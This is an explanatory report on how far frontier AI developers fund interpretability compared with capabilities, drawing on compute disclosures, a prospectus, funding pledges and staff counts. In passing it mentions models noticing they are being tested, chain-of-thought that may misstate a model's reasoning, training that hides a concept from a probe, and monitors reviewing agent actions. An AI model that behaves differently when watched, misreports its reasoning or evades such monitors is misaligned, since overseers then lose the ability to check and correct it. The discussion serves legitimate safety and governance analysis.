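# How Much Frontier AI Developers Invest in Understanding Their Models

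## What is being compared, and the claim under test

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They spend heavily on capabilities work, which is the research, engineering and training runs that make models able to do more. They also fund safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm. Interpretability is the part of safety research that studies what happens inside a model as it produces an output. Outsiders don't know exactly how much the companies spend on interpretability, only that it is far less than they spend on capabilities.

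Some people expect the market to narrow that gap. Businesses want AI they can rely on, so a developer that understands its models should have a better product. Whether that is right depends on how developers make their models reliable.

### Why the makers do not know how a model works

A conventional program follows instructions that a person wrote. If the tip button in a food delivery app fails, a programmer can read the code and find the faulty line. The developer of a language model instead chooses the layout of the network, a body of text and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes the weights by hand or decides what any one of them is for, so the model has no such lines to read. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems, which include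 his own company's products, are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah.

A developer's engineers can print every weight in a model and record every activation, the numbers the network computes as it handles a particular input. But they lack a way to translate those numbers into an explanation of the model's behaviour. When a model summarises a financial document and gets one figure wrong, they can have the complete arithmetic in front of them and still not know why the model made the mistake.

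Interpretability is the attempt to translate a model's internal workings into terms people can understand, though the word is used loosely. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that it had no formal technical meaning. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, treats it as a branch of AI safety and likens it to an MRI scan, a comparison it takes from Amodei. Mechanistic interpretability, the more ambitious kind, tries to identify a model's internal parts and how they jointly produce behaviour. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic traced how a component for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", which together with "capital" activates one for "Austin".

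*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives two main reasons for wanting to understand a model, high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, and both have obvious commercial value to companies. The paper also warns that explanations of an opaque model produced by a second model are often unreliable. It recommends using models simple enough for people to understand directly, which large language models are not.

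### Ways of looking inside

White-box methods inspect a model's activations or weights. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, for example by grading its answers to a thousand questions.

A linear probe is the simplest white-box tool, a small classifier that checks a model's activations for one property. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers record a model's activations while it processes many texts about cats, average them, and treat the result as a direction in the space of all possible activations. When new activations point roughly that way, the model is probably processing something about cats. A similar probe for harmful intent can serve as an alarm. Probes explain very little about how the model reaches an answer, and they can miss versions of a concept that the researchers' examples left out. Developers still use them. Anthropic built one to estimate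 how often its Claude Mythos Preview model registered that it was in a test, and the estimate was 8 to 17% of the time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find all of a network's concepts at once. Single neurons rarely represent one concept, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The autoencoder is a second network that redescribes the first network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature has a readable meaning. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in a mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. The features' meanings have proved less reliable than they first seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, and later experiments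 have cast doubt on how much the method adds to plain probes.

Steering alters a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers turn a feature up or down while the model runs and observe what changes. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering is useful for checking whether a feature causes a behaviour, since turning off a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour should not change it.

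Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is a black-box method, because it is text the model produces rather than a direct view of the network's internals. The chain of thought can give investigators excellent leads, but it may omit or misstate what in the network determined the answer, and investigators cannot tell from the text alone whether it does.

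### One fault and several repairs

Suppose a chatbot flatters its users. For example, it calls an unworkable business plan visionary, and similar things happen often enough that customers complain.

The developer could add a line to the chatbot's standing instructions asking for candour, retrain the model on a few thousand conversations in which the right answer is blunt, filter out gushing replies, or restore last month's version. Each is a behavioural patch, which changes what the model does without establishing the internal cause of the fault. If the complaints stop, the patch has worked for customers, but nobody knows whether the model has lost its tendency to flatter or only stopped flattering in the kinds of conversation the retraining covered.

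A root-cause diagnosis establishes why the fault arose. Researchers studying the model's internals might find a feature that becomes active when a user seems attached to an idea, and trace its effect on the praise that follows. If they turned the feature down, they might see the praise drop while the rest of the answer stayed sound. They could then look for the same feature in conversations nobody had complained about, such as medical ones, where flattery might mean agreeing with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis.

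The cause of a model's behavior can also be in its training data. For example, an engineer might find from the training records that replies were rewarded when users gave them a thumbs-up, and that users had been giving the thumbs-up to flattery. If she removes that signal, retrains the model, and the flattery stops, she has diagnosed the problem without examining the model's internals. She could confirm the diagnosis by restoring the signal and checking that the flattery returns. Engineers can also diagnose faults in the surrounding software, such as a server that loads the wrong instructions, without examining the model's internals.

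Looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a diagnosis either. An engineer who finds a "flattery" direction with a probe and suppresses it on every request has used a white-box method to apply a patch, without establishing why the model flatters. Any repair therefore raises two separate questions, whether anyone established the cause and whether they needed the model's internals to do it.

### The argument that understanding pays

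The claim under test, in its strongest form, is that developers who understand their models will sell more, and that the profit will pay for the work of understanding them. The argument is that customers want reliability, especially those with a lot to lose, and that a developer must know why a model behaves as it does to make it reliable in situations that nobody thought to test.

Amodei argues much of this from inside the industry. He says businesses keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because developers cannot set firm limits on its errors. Mortgage lenders are also legally required to explain their decisions, which is a further barrier to using AI. He thinks behavioural tests are inherently limited too. Developers can block only the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that somebody has already found, and he compares testing for deception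 by talking to the model to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He wrote that Anthropic, which had set itself a 2027 goal for interpretability, would try to turn the work into "a unique advantage", especially in industries where explanations are highly valued, and that competitors who did not want this to happen should invest too.

That is an argument that understanding models can be profitable, but the essay also gives reasons to doubt that it is profitable enough to keep up with capabilities. Amodei complains that interpretability gets less attention than the stream of model releases. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give it more resources, and he asks governments for disclosure rules and for export controls that would give it more time, which suggests that he doesn't trust the market alone to close the gap.

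Other support for the claim is suggestive and indirect. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reports that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and controllable, which helped it win business from large companies. He notes that Amodei's warnings also serve as marketing. However, he singles out the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which shapes the model's conduct and does not require examining its internals. He does not credit interpretability with the improved reliability.

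Fear of loss could have some of the same effect as hope of gain. In its S-1, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors that a serious safety incident could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. The warning covers an incident involving any company's frontier AI, as Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to want safe models, but its own research protects it only in part if a rival's failure can seriously harm its business too.

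The LessWrong forum post *black boxes for low stakes interpretable ai for high stakes* suggests that financial incentives alone might enforce better interpretability standards in radiology. The precedent it cites is less encouraging. When the American College of Radiology offered voluntary accreditation for mammography in 1987, only half applied, and only half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992.

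### The argument that patches pay

On the opposing view, customers do want reliability, but developers can supply it without understanding their models. If patches are cheap and the patched model is good enough to sell, developers seeking profit will fund patches rather than understanding. HackerNoon's *Let’s talk about interpretability, transparency, explainability, and the trust headache* comes close to this position, arguing that people who use AI to look for ideas need to see how it works, but that performance matters most for safe and reliable automation at scale. Similarly, employers hire people on references and a track record, without knowing how their brains work.

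This view is most persuasive about faults that are frequent and visible. If a chatbot's flattery annoys thousands of customers, the developer can use their complaints to decide what to patch, and later complaints to check whether the patch worked. The view is much less persuasive about a failure that appears once in ten million requests, or only when the model is not being tested. Customers cannot refuse to pay over a fault they cannot see. Understanding the model would add the most in these cases, but the market rewards it least there, unless a disaster, an insurer or a law makes such failures expensive for the developer.

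The dispute is over whether reliability requires understanding, and both sides could be partly right. If engineers can usually trace faults to training data, the profit motive may well lead developers to fund root-cause diagnosis but spend very little on interpretability. The claim would then hold in a weak sense of "understanding", but the models' internals would be as obscure as before.

### What each view predicts

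| Evidence | If profit pays for understanding | If profit pays for patches |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Interpretability's share grows as sales to businesses grow | Its share stays small; the money goes to testing, retraining and filters |
| Staffing | Teams grow, and some of their members work on product reliability | Teams stay small and apart from products |
| Public targets | Dated goals that companies keep or tighten | Goals that slip or soften at no cost in sales |
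| Repairs | Reports name an internal cause, and the fix follows from it | Reports describe rollbacks, new instructions, filters and retraining |
| Purchases | Customers pay more for a model whose workings the developer can explain | Customers buy on price, performance and test results |

Spending on interpretability is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei says that he and his co-founders made interpretability central to Anthropic when they started it, so a large budget there may reflect their conviction rather than customer demand. A small budget is also ambiguous because, as he points out, many parts of the work don't need huge computing resources. Repairs and purchases are stronger evidence, because an engineer who has to fix a broken product by a deadline will use whatever works, and a customer who pays extra for an explanation shows how much it is worth to them.

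Amodei recommends keeping interpretability largely out of training and using it as an independent check, partly because training against a measurement of a model's internals can make that measurement unreliable. Astral Codex Ten explains that if a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects some concept, training may move the concept to where the probe can't detect it. A company that followed Amodei's advice would use interpretability to find faults and retraining to fix them. Its report of a repair would therefore support the claim only if it described how the company found the cause.

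### A share of what?

"Investment" in interpretability can mean a share of all spending, of research staff or of AI R&D compute (the computing power a developer uses for research and model development, as opposed to serving customers). A hypothetical developer might spend $20 billion a year, including $12 billion on AI R&D compute, and employ 1,000 researchers. If 60 of them work on interpretability, are paid $1 million each a year and use 1% of the R&D compute, interpretability has 6% of the research staff, 1% of the R&D compute and 0.9% of all spending ($60 million in pay plus $120 million in computing). A critic who quotes the 0.9% and a company that quotes the 6% would both be accurate.

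Each denominator has its own bias. Chips dominate total spending. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts Anthropic's expenses in the tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly for chips and computing. Research that relies on people's time will always look small as a share of that total. A staff count avoids this problem but overstates such research, since a researcher with almost no computing power counts the same as one with a large cluster. R&D compute is the best guide to how a company divides its scarcest research resource, but it understates work that needs little compute.

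News reports can also misstate the denominator. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed compute allocation as one of three things developers should report. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the company's own figure as 6% of AI R&D compute spent on safety in one week of July, or 12% within the part of the work that AI agents directed. Safety here covered alignment, evaluations and interpretability, so interpretability's share was smaller by an unknown amount. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported the same figures as 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources", spent on "safety monitoring". That wording expands the denominator from AI R&D compute to all of Anthropic's compute and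 describes the safety work as monitoring.

A made-up disclosure shows the difference. It comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes slowing AI development by limiting the compute that goes to capabilities. In the example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities R&D and 4% to other R&D, while most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The 4% of all compute is about 6% of R&D compute.

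The comparison also depends on which work is classed as safety and which as capabilities. Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Dean and Larsen are stricter and count anything with a positive effect on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact classification and prefer to err towards capabilities, because companies could otherwise relabel their work to escape a limit. That makes sense for slowing AI down, but when measuring investment in understanding, it may mean counting interpretability that improves a product as capabilities work. The safety figures would then be most likely to omit the spending that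 would best support the commercial claim.

Outside audits would do more to keep companies honest about their compute use than to show how much of it goes to interpretability. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that third parties verify how companies divide their compute, for example between AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers. Readers could find interpretability's share only if the accounts listed it separately.

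## What company accounts and compute records show

The most direct published figure comes from Anthropic, which disclosed on 17 September 2026 that about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July. Its S-1, published in late October, includes accounts for the first half of the year. Together, these give a rough dollar figure for Anthropic's safety research compute, but interpretability's share is unknown.

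### One week in July

According to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an article in the Israeli business press, Anthropic took a snapshot of how it used all its computing resources that week. A week is a short sample, because an AI developer's compute use rises and falls with large training runs. Suppose a company's safety researchers use 60 units of compute every week while its other R&D uses 940, most of it for one large training run. Safety's share is 6%. When the run ends and other R&D drops to 540 units, the share rises to 10%, although the safety researchers are doing the same work. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A delay like that may be good for safety, but it would also raise safety's share of compute without adding any safety research.

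When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which lowers the figure. For example, if such work took another 4% of R&D compute, a company that split it evenly between the two categories would report 8% for safety instead of 6%. The figure also includes evaluations, which makes it a worse guide to interpretability. Evaluators mostly give a model tasks and grade what it does, so a company could double its testing and report a much higher safety share without learning more about the model's internals.

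According to Infobae, Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. This is a fair point about linear probes, which one researcher can train with little compute, but it is less convincing about the larger interpretability projects, some of which have used a great deal.

Anthropic took these measurements itself, but it says it will bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor metrics like these. It also expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down together. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic plans to publish the metrics regularly. A series would be much more useful than the first figure, because the claim that profit pays for understanding implies a rising share, which one week of data can't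 show.

### What the 12% measures

News outlets disagree about what Anthropic's 12% figure means. Mint, Infobae and Globes treat it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead treats it as AI-driven work's share of all AI R&D compute, in which case it would not measure safety work. Ghaffary gives a range of 6 to 12%, "depending on the type of research being done".

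Mint's interpretation is the best supported. Outlets writing in English, Spanish and Hebrew published the same interpretation within about a day of the announcement, and Ghaffary's range makes sense only if both numbers are shares devoted to safety. EconoTimes published its version more than five weeks later.

On that reading, safety work made up 12% of agent-driven R&D compute but only 6% of all R&D compute, so its share of the rest must have been below 6%. If agents drove a quarter of R&D compute, for example, their safety work would have used 3% of the total. The other 3% would have come from the remaining three quarters, where safety's share would have been 4%. Agents can't have driven more than half of R&D compute, because 12% of anything over half is more than 6% of the whole.

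Safety researchers may hand more of their work to agents than their colleagues do, or the safety tasks that suit agents, such as running thousands of automated tests, may use a lot of compute. The percentages fit both explanations, and only the first would suggest that agents are giving safety research an unusual boost.

Ghaffary's phrase "safety monitoring" can also confuse readers because Anthropic runs a large monitoring operation. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action Anthropic's internal agents take before it goes ahead, and that it analysed more than a billion decisions in August. A separate system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human. These systems track what agents do, so a company that uses more agents has to run more monitoring. It could spend heavily on this without doing any research into why an agent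 misbehaves.

### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic confidentially filed a draft S-1 in June 2026. It filed the public version on 26 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the filing's compute figures.

| | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
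|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last two rows are Tom's Hardware's own estimates. For 2026, it starts with the $8.95 billion total and subtracts the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion for free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about 66% of the total. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

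Anthropic's accounts do not show how much it spends on safety research. The draft that Reuters reviewed in September did not include the figure, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Tom's Hardware lists the main costs in the public version as serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Safety research, including interpretability, would fall under R&D.

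Applying July's 6% to the $5.93 billion gives a guess of about $0.36 billion for the computing behind all safety work over the six months. That would be about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the period, or roughly half of its $693 million operating loss.

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It applies a share measured during the week in July to spending from the half-year that had just ended. The share and the spending also cover different activities, because the $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, some of which may be unrelated to AI R&D. If a third of the money went to unrelated use, the safety figure would fall to about $0.24 billion. The 6% is also a share of computing power rather than of spending. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and if its safety researchers work mainly on older, cheaper ones, their share of the bill is below 6%.

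It is unclear how much of the $0.36 billion went to interpretability. A tenth would be $36 million, and half would be $180 million. The total excludes researchers' pay, which may be the larger cost for work that depends mostly on people's time.

Anthropic spent about five times as much on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. If safety's share had been a constant 6%, spending on its compute would have risen from about $72 million to $356 million. An interpretability team would then have had far more compute to work with, even though the company's priorities had not changed. But safety's share in 2025 may have been higher or lower than 6%, so the accounts can't show whether it rose or fell while revenue grew fourteenfold.

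Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. One percent of that compute would be more than Anthropic's safety researchers used in the first half of 2026.

### Plenty of money, too few chips

Anthropic could easily afford to spend more on interpretability. The blogger thezvi, citing the company's S-1, notes that it held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June. Compute is much scarcer. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, and Anthropic tells investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

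The real cost of safety research is the value of what the chips could otherwise have done. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in six months from $2.38 billion of serving costs, or nearly $7 for each dollar. At that rate, the estimated $0.36 billion of safety compute could have brought in about $2.4 billion in sales. That figure is probably too high, since additional customers may pay less than the average one, and chips bought for training may not suit customer traffic. Even so, it suggests that safety work costs a company short of compute several times what appears in its accounts.

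The same reasoning applies to capabilities research, for which Anthropic gives up far more revenue, but with a clear commercial reason. It tells investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. By contrast, it describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear. A company deciding on profit alone would therefore have a much stronger reason to give its next chips to model development than to interpretability.

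The small compute share is only weak evidence that companies fund patches because they expect to profit from them. Interpretability teams could also use little compute because they lack good ideas or engineers rather than chips. Anthropic also wrote the prospectus for potential investors, and Thezvi thinks it downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, Anthropic cares more about the work than it tells investors, and its safety budget reflects something other than expected profit.

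### What interpretability projects use

Accounts of individual projects give a better idea of why interpretability uses compute. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes the work behind the company's sparse autoencoders. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text and save its activations. They shuffle them so that the autoencoder does not learn patterns that depend on the order of the text, then train the autoencoder on them. Finally, they search for the passages that activate each feature most strongly to work out what the feature might mean.

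At first the training data fitted on one graphics chip. By the time of the team's 2023 paper on a small model, the dataset had grown to 100 billion data points of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes, and shuffling it had become a serious problem. In the team's first method, every job read the whole dataset and wrote its own part of the result, which took hours and later days. In the replacement, each job reads only its own slice, shuffles it and deals it into a hundred smaller files. If the resulting piles are still too big for one machine's memory, the jobs repeat the process. Two passes can handle 10 terabytes, and three can handle 1,000 terabytes.

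The later search for examples covered 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and millions of features. For each feature, the software had to find the tokens that activated it most, plus a random sample of weaker cases, then calculate how the feature behaved on the surrounding text. This required a lot of data processing, but Anthropic named engineering rather than chips as one of the main bottlenecks, and it wrote the post largely to recruit engineers.

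The post also explains why the spending grew. The team did not know at first whether sparse autoencoders would work. As experiments succeeded, it became more confident, built better infrastructure and ran larger experiments. It held back on infrastructure for ideas that had not yet succeeded. In this account, research results drove the investment, with no role given to customers.

In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for interpreting its open Gemma 2 models. It said that training them took about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It also reported saving about 20 pebibytes of activations for the project, some 200 times Anthropic's 100 terabytes.

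That ratio suggests that interpretability can take a lot of compute. Gemma 2 is small compared with frontier models, and nobody has shown that the ratio holds for larger ones. If it did, and a developer's flagship training run took a third of its R&D compute, a similar set of autoencoders for the flagship would use 5% of R&D compute. That is nearly all of the share that Anthropic gave to safety work of every kind in July. A developer that gave safety the same share would have to study only a few layers, use simpler tools or wait for methods that need less compute.

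### OpenAI's 20% and what companies publish now

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In 2023 it pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It set up a "superalignment" team to do the work.

OpenAI promised alignment 20% of a fixed amount of compute, so alignment's share could shrink as the company's total grew. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in the first year, reserved 20 of them for alignment every year, and doubled its total annually. Alignment would get 20% in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. On a narrower reading, in which the 20 units had to last all four years, it would get 5% in the first year and about 0.6% in the last. On either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given alignment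 a smaller share than Anthropic reported for safety in July 2026.

OpenAI does not appear to have delivered the 20% of compute it promised its Superalignment team. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and had never delivered the 20%. Accounts from a departing leader and unnamed sources are weaker evidence than an audit, but OpenAI had set up no public accounting that could have contradicted them.

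OpenAI has since published a different kind of sensitive information, its internal perplexity measurements, which Thezvi covers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common measure for future efforts to slow AI development, and acknowledged that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, said this was more than Anthropic had shared. But perplexity measures the results of the first stage of training, not how a company divides its compute between capabilities and safety, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%.

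Globes reports that Anthropic shared its measurement methods to encourage other companies to do the same. In November 2026 Lifland was still proposing regular reports on compute use as a first step towards slowing frontier AI development, which suggests that they had not become standard practice. The 6% figure is weak evidence of what is typical in the industry, because Anthropic presents itself as a safety-first company and chose to publish. A rival with a lower share would have less reason to publish its figure.

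Ordinary records could show how much each company invests in understanding its models. Dean and Larsen want each company to keep a database of every job run on its chips, listing the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data. Their sample entries distinguish R&D from customer traffic, internal use and monitoring. If staff also tagged interpretability jobs, an auditor could add up the chip-hours those jobs used.

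Dean and Larsen designed these records to verify limits on capabilities work. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat, which may be good enough for a limit on work that uses more than half of a company's compute. But all of Anthropic's safety work came to around 4% of its compute (6% of the 66% that went to training, research and internal use), so an error of six percentage points could hide all of it. Westover and Sheffield likewise treat work that needs little compute as negligible, since misclassifying it would hardly affect the pace of AI progress. Tolerating that error and neglecting small uses of compute are both sensible for slowing AI development, but they would leave interpretability as poorly measured as it is now.

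Compute logs would also miss most of the cost of research that depends on people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety. Its proposed metrics include capital's share of AI R&D spending, which would separate spending on resources such as chips from spending on people. If developers reported this share separately for interpretability, it would show whether a small compute share reflected a small effort or just a method that needed little compute.

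### How much would be enough

Several people have proposed figures for the share developers should invest in understanding their models, or for something close to it. The figures use different bases, and none is specific to interpretability.

| Source | Share for safety | Of what | What kind of number it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6% | AI R&D compute | The company's own measurement of one week |
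| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by then, over four years | A pledge |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI R&D budgets | A judgement about what is needed |
| Gan, 2026 | 5% | All compute | An assumption in a model |

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that safety and ethical use should receive a third or more of AI R&D budgets, a target that reflects a judgement about priorities. Because it includes ethical use, the target is broader than safety research, and a company could count work that Anthropic's 6% leaves out. Because it applies to budgets, a company could in principle meet part of it by hiring people instead of buying chips.

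In practice, a frontier developer would not come close to spending a third of its R&D budget on safety through hiring alone. The hypothetical company with $12 billion of R&D compute and 1,000 researchers at $1 million each has an R&D budget of $13 billion, a third of which is about $4.3 billion. If all the researchers worked on safety, their pay would cover $1 billion of that, and the company would still need to give safety about 28% of its R&D compute. Anthropic's reported share of R&D compute for safety was less than a quarter as large.

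The 5% comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. The starting split is 50% for capabilities, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Safety therefore gets 5 of the 55 percentage points that go to research, or about 9% of R&D compute. Anthropic's 6% is below even that 9%, though Gan chose the 5% to describe a developer going at full speed, not as a target.

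The model follows the developer through a "takeoff period" of 18 months, in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. If x is capability research's share of compute, K is the total amount of compute and F is the level of capability already reached, capability grows at the rate

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here φ(F) is the help researchers get from existing AI, which speeds up research as the models improve. The exponent ε determines how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan sets it to one half, so halving capability research's share of compute slows progress to about 71% of its former pace instead of 50%.

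In Gan's model, risk grows with each month that a capable system is in use and with each increase in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk, so compute used for it early reduces risk more than compute used late. If the developer moves at full speed, the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario is 75%. Gan states that this number comes from judgements about risk and is not an estimate.

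Gan asks where the compute should come from if safety research gets more. If it comes from customers, they lose some service now and capabilities arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but customers wait longer for the finished technology. In the main scenario, taking compute from customers is better if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute once the takeoff is over. Below that level, finishing early is worth less to them, and some of the compute should come from capability research as well. When customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service and the developer spends most of the extra safety compute early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If it starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

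Gan then applies the model to the accounts of one frontier developer, whose figures match Anthropic's. At least 73% of its compute spending does not go to serving paying customers. In the model, the developer loses less by taking compute for safety from capability research than from customers whenever capability research's share exceeds 64%. Gan concludes that, given these accounts, capability research should give up compute for safety even if customers could use all the compute it frees.

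That conclusion depends on counting nearly all of the 73% as capability research, but some of it is not. Free access to Claude may account for up to 7 percentage points. If 6% of the remainder is safety work, capability research accounts for between 62% and 69%, and subtracting Anthropic's other internal uses would lower that range. The true figure could be on either side of 64%, so the published accounts are not enough to determine who should pay.

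The more important assumption for interpretability is that how fast safety knowledge grows in Gan's model depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount. A developer that multiplies its compute by five and keeps the same split learns no faster about safety. On that assumption, Anthropic's safety researchers would have gained nothing from the growth in spending between 2025 and 2026 unless their share also rose. If the amount is what matters, they may have gained a great deal.

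Both assumptions suit some of the work. A project like Gemma Scope has to process activations from the model it studies, so it needs more compute as models get bigger. A team with a fixed amount would fall behind, which makes share of compute the better measure for such projects. A team tracing how one model identifies the capital of Texas mostly needs time and good ideas, so neither the share nor the amount of compute is a good guide to its progress.

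Gan also finds that a developer loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how productive the research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities. Interpretability that improves a product may well fall under that exception.

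## What counts of staff, vacancies and papers show

Compute records miss much of the cost of research that depends on people, and a count of the researchers could fill that gap. The best available count, an outside estimate from 2025, lists about 40 full-time technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These numbers cover all technical safety work, so they are only an upper limit on the size of the interpretability teams, and that limit may be too low if the estimate missed people.

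### Ninety people at four companies

The estimate comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post whose author listed 70 organisations that do technical safety research and guessed how many full-time equivalents each had. (Two people who spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent.) The guesses for active organisations add up to about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide, including 90 at frontier developers.

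| Developer | Full-time technical safety staff, 2025 | Main field, according to the author |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Interpretability |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Miscellaneous technical safety |
| OpenAI | 15 | Safety of language models |
| Meta | 5 | Safety of language models |
| xAI | No entry | No entry |

The author assigned all of each organisation's staff to a single field. Anthropic's 40 therefore all count as interpretability staff, although the company also does other safety research, including alignment work under Jan Leike, according to Observer (2026). The author mentions Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team as an example of the teams included, but the table doesn't show how many of the company's 30 staff belong to it, or how many of OpenAI's 15 work on interpretability.

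Meta's entry is for a tiny alignment and safety group that dates from 2025, and the author does not list interpretability as the group's main field. xAI has no entry because the author did not identify a safety group there, but some of its engineers may still study its models' internals.

Nine other organisations appear under interpretability, with 82 staff in total. The largest is Goodfire, a specialist start-up, with 29. If the guesses are roughly right, Goodfire had about as many people as Google DeepMind had in all its technical safety research.

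Observer also reports that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah heads the company's interpretability research. A co-founder can protect a team that a manager with a sales target would cut, so the team's size is a poor measure of customer demand.

### How to count a team from outside

The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* based its estimate for each organisation on the organisation's staff page, LinkedIn, and its publications and the people associated with them. For the large developers, it also used research agendas, such as Google DeepMind's, to estimate how many people the work would need. The final number was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

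All of these sources have gaps. A staff page helps with a charity of ten people but not with a company of thousands, which may not publish one. LinkedIn profiles often give a job title like "research engineer" without naming a team. Author lists can make a team look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose an interpretability paper has 25 authors, of whom 6 are interns who have since left, 4 are academics and 5 are engineers who spent a month on it. An outsider who counts names gets 25, but the permanent team may be the other 10 authors plus 8 people who worked on something the company never published.

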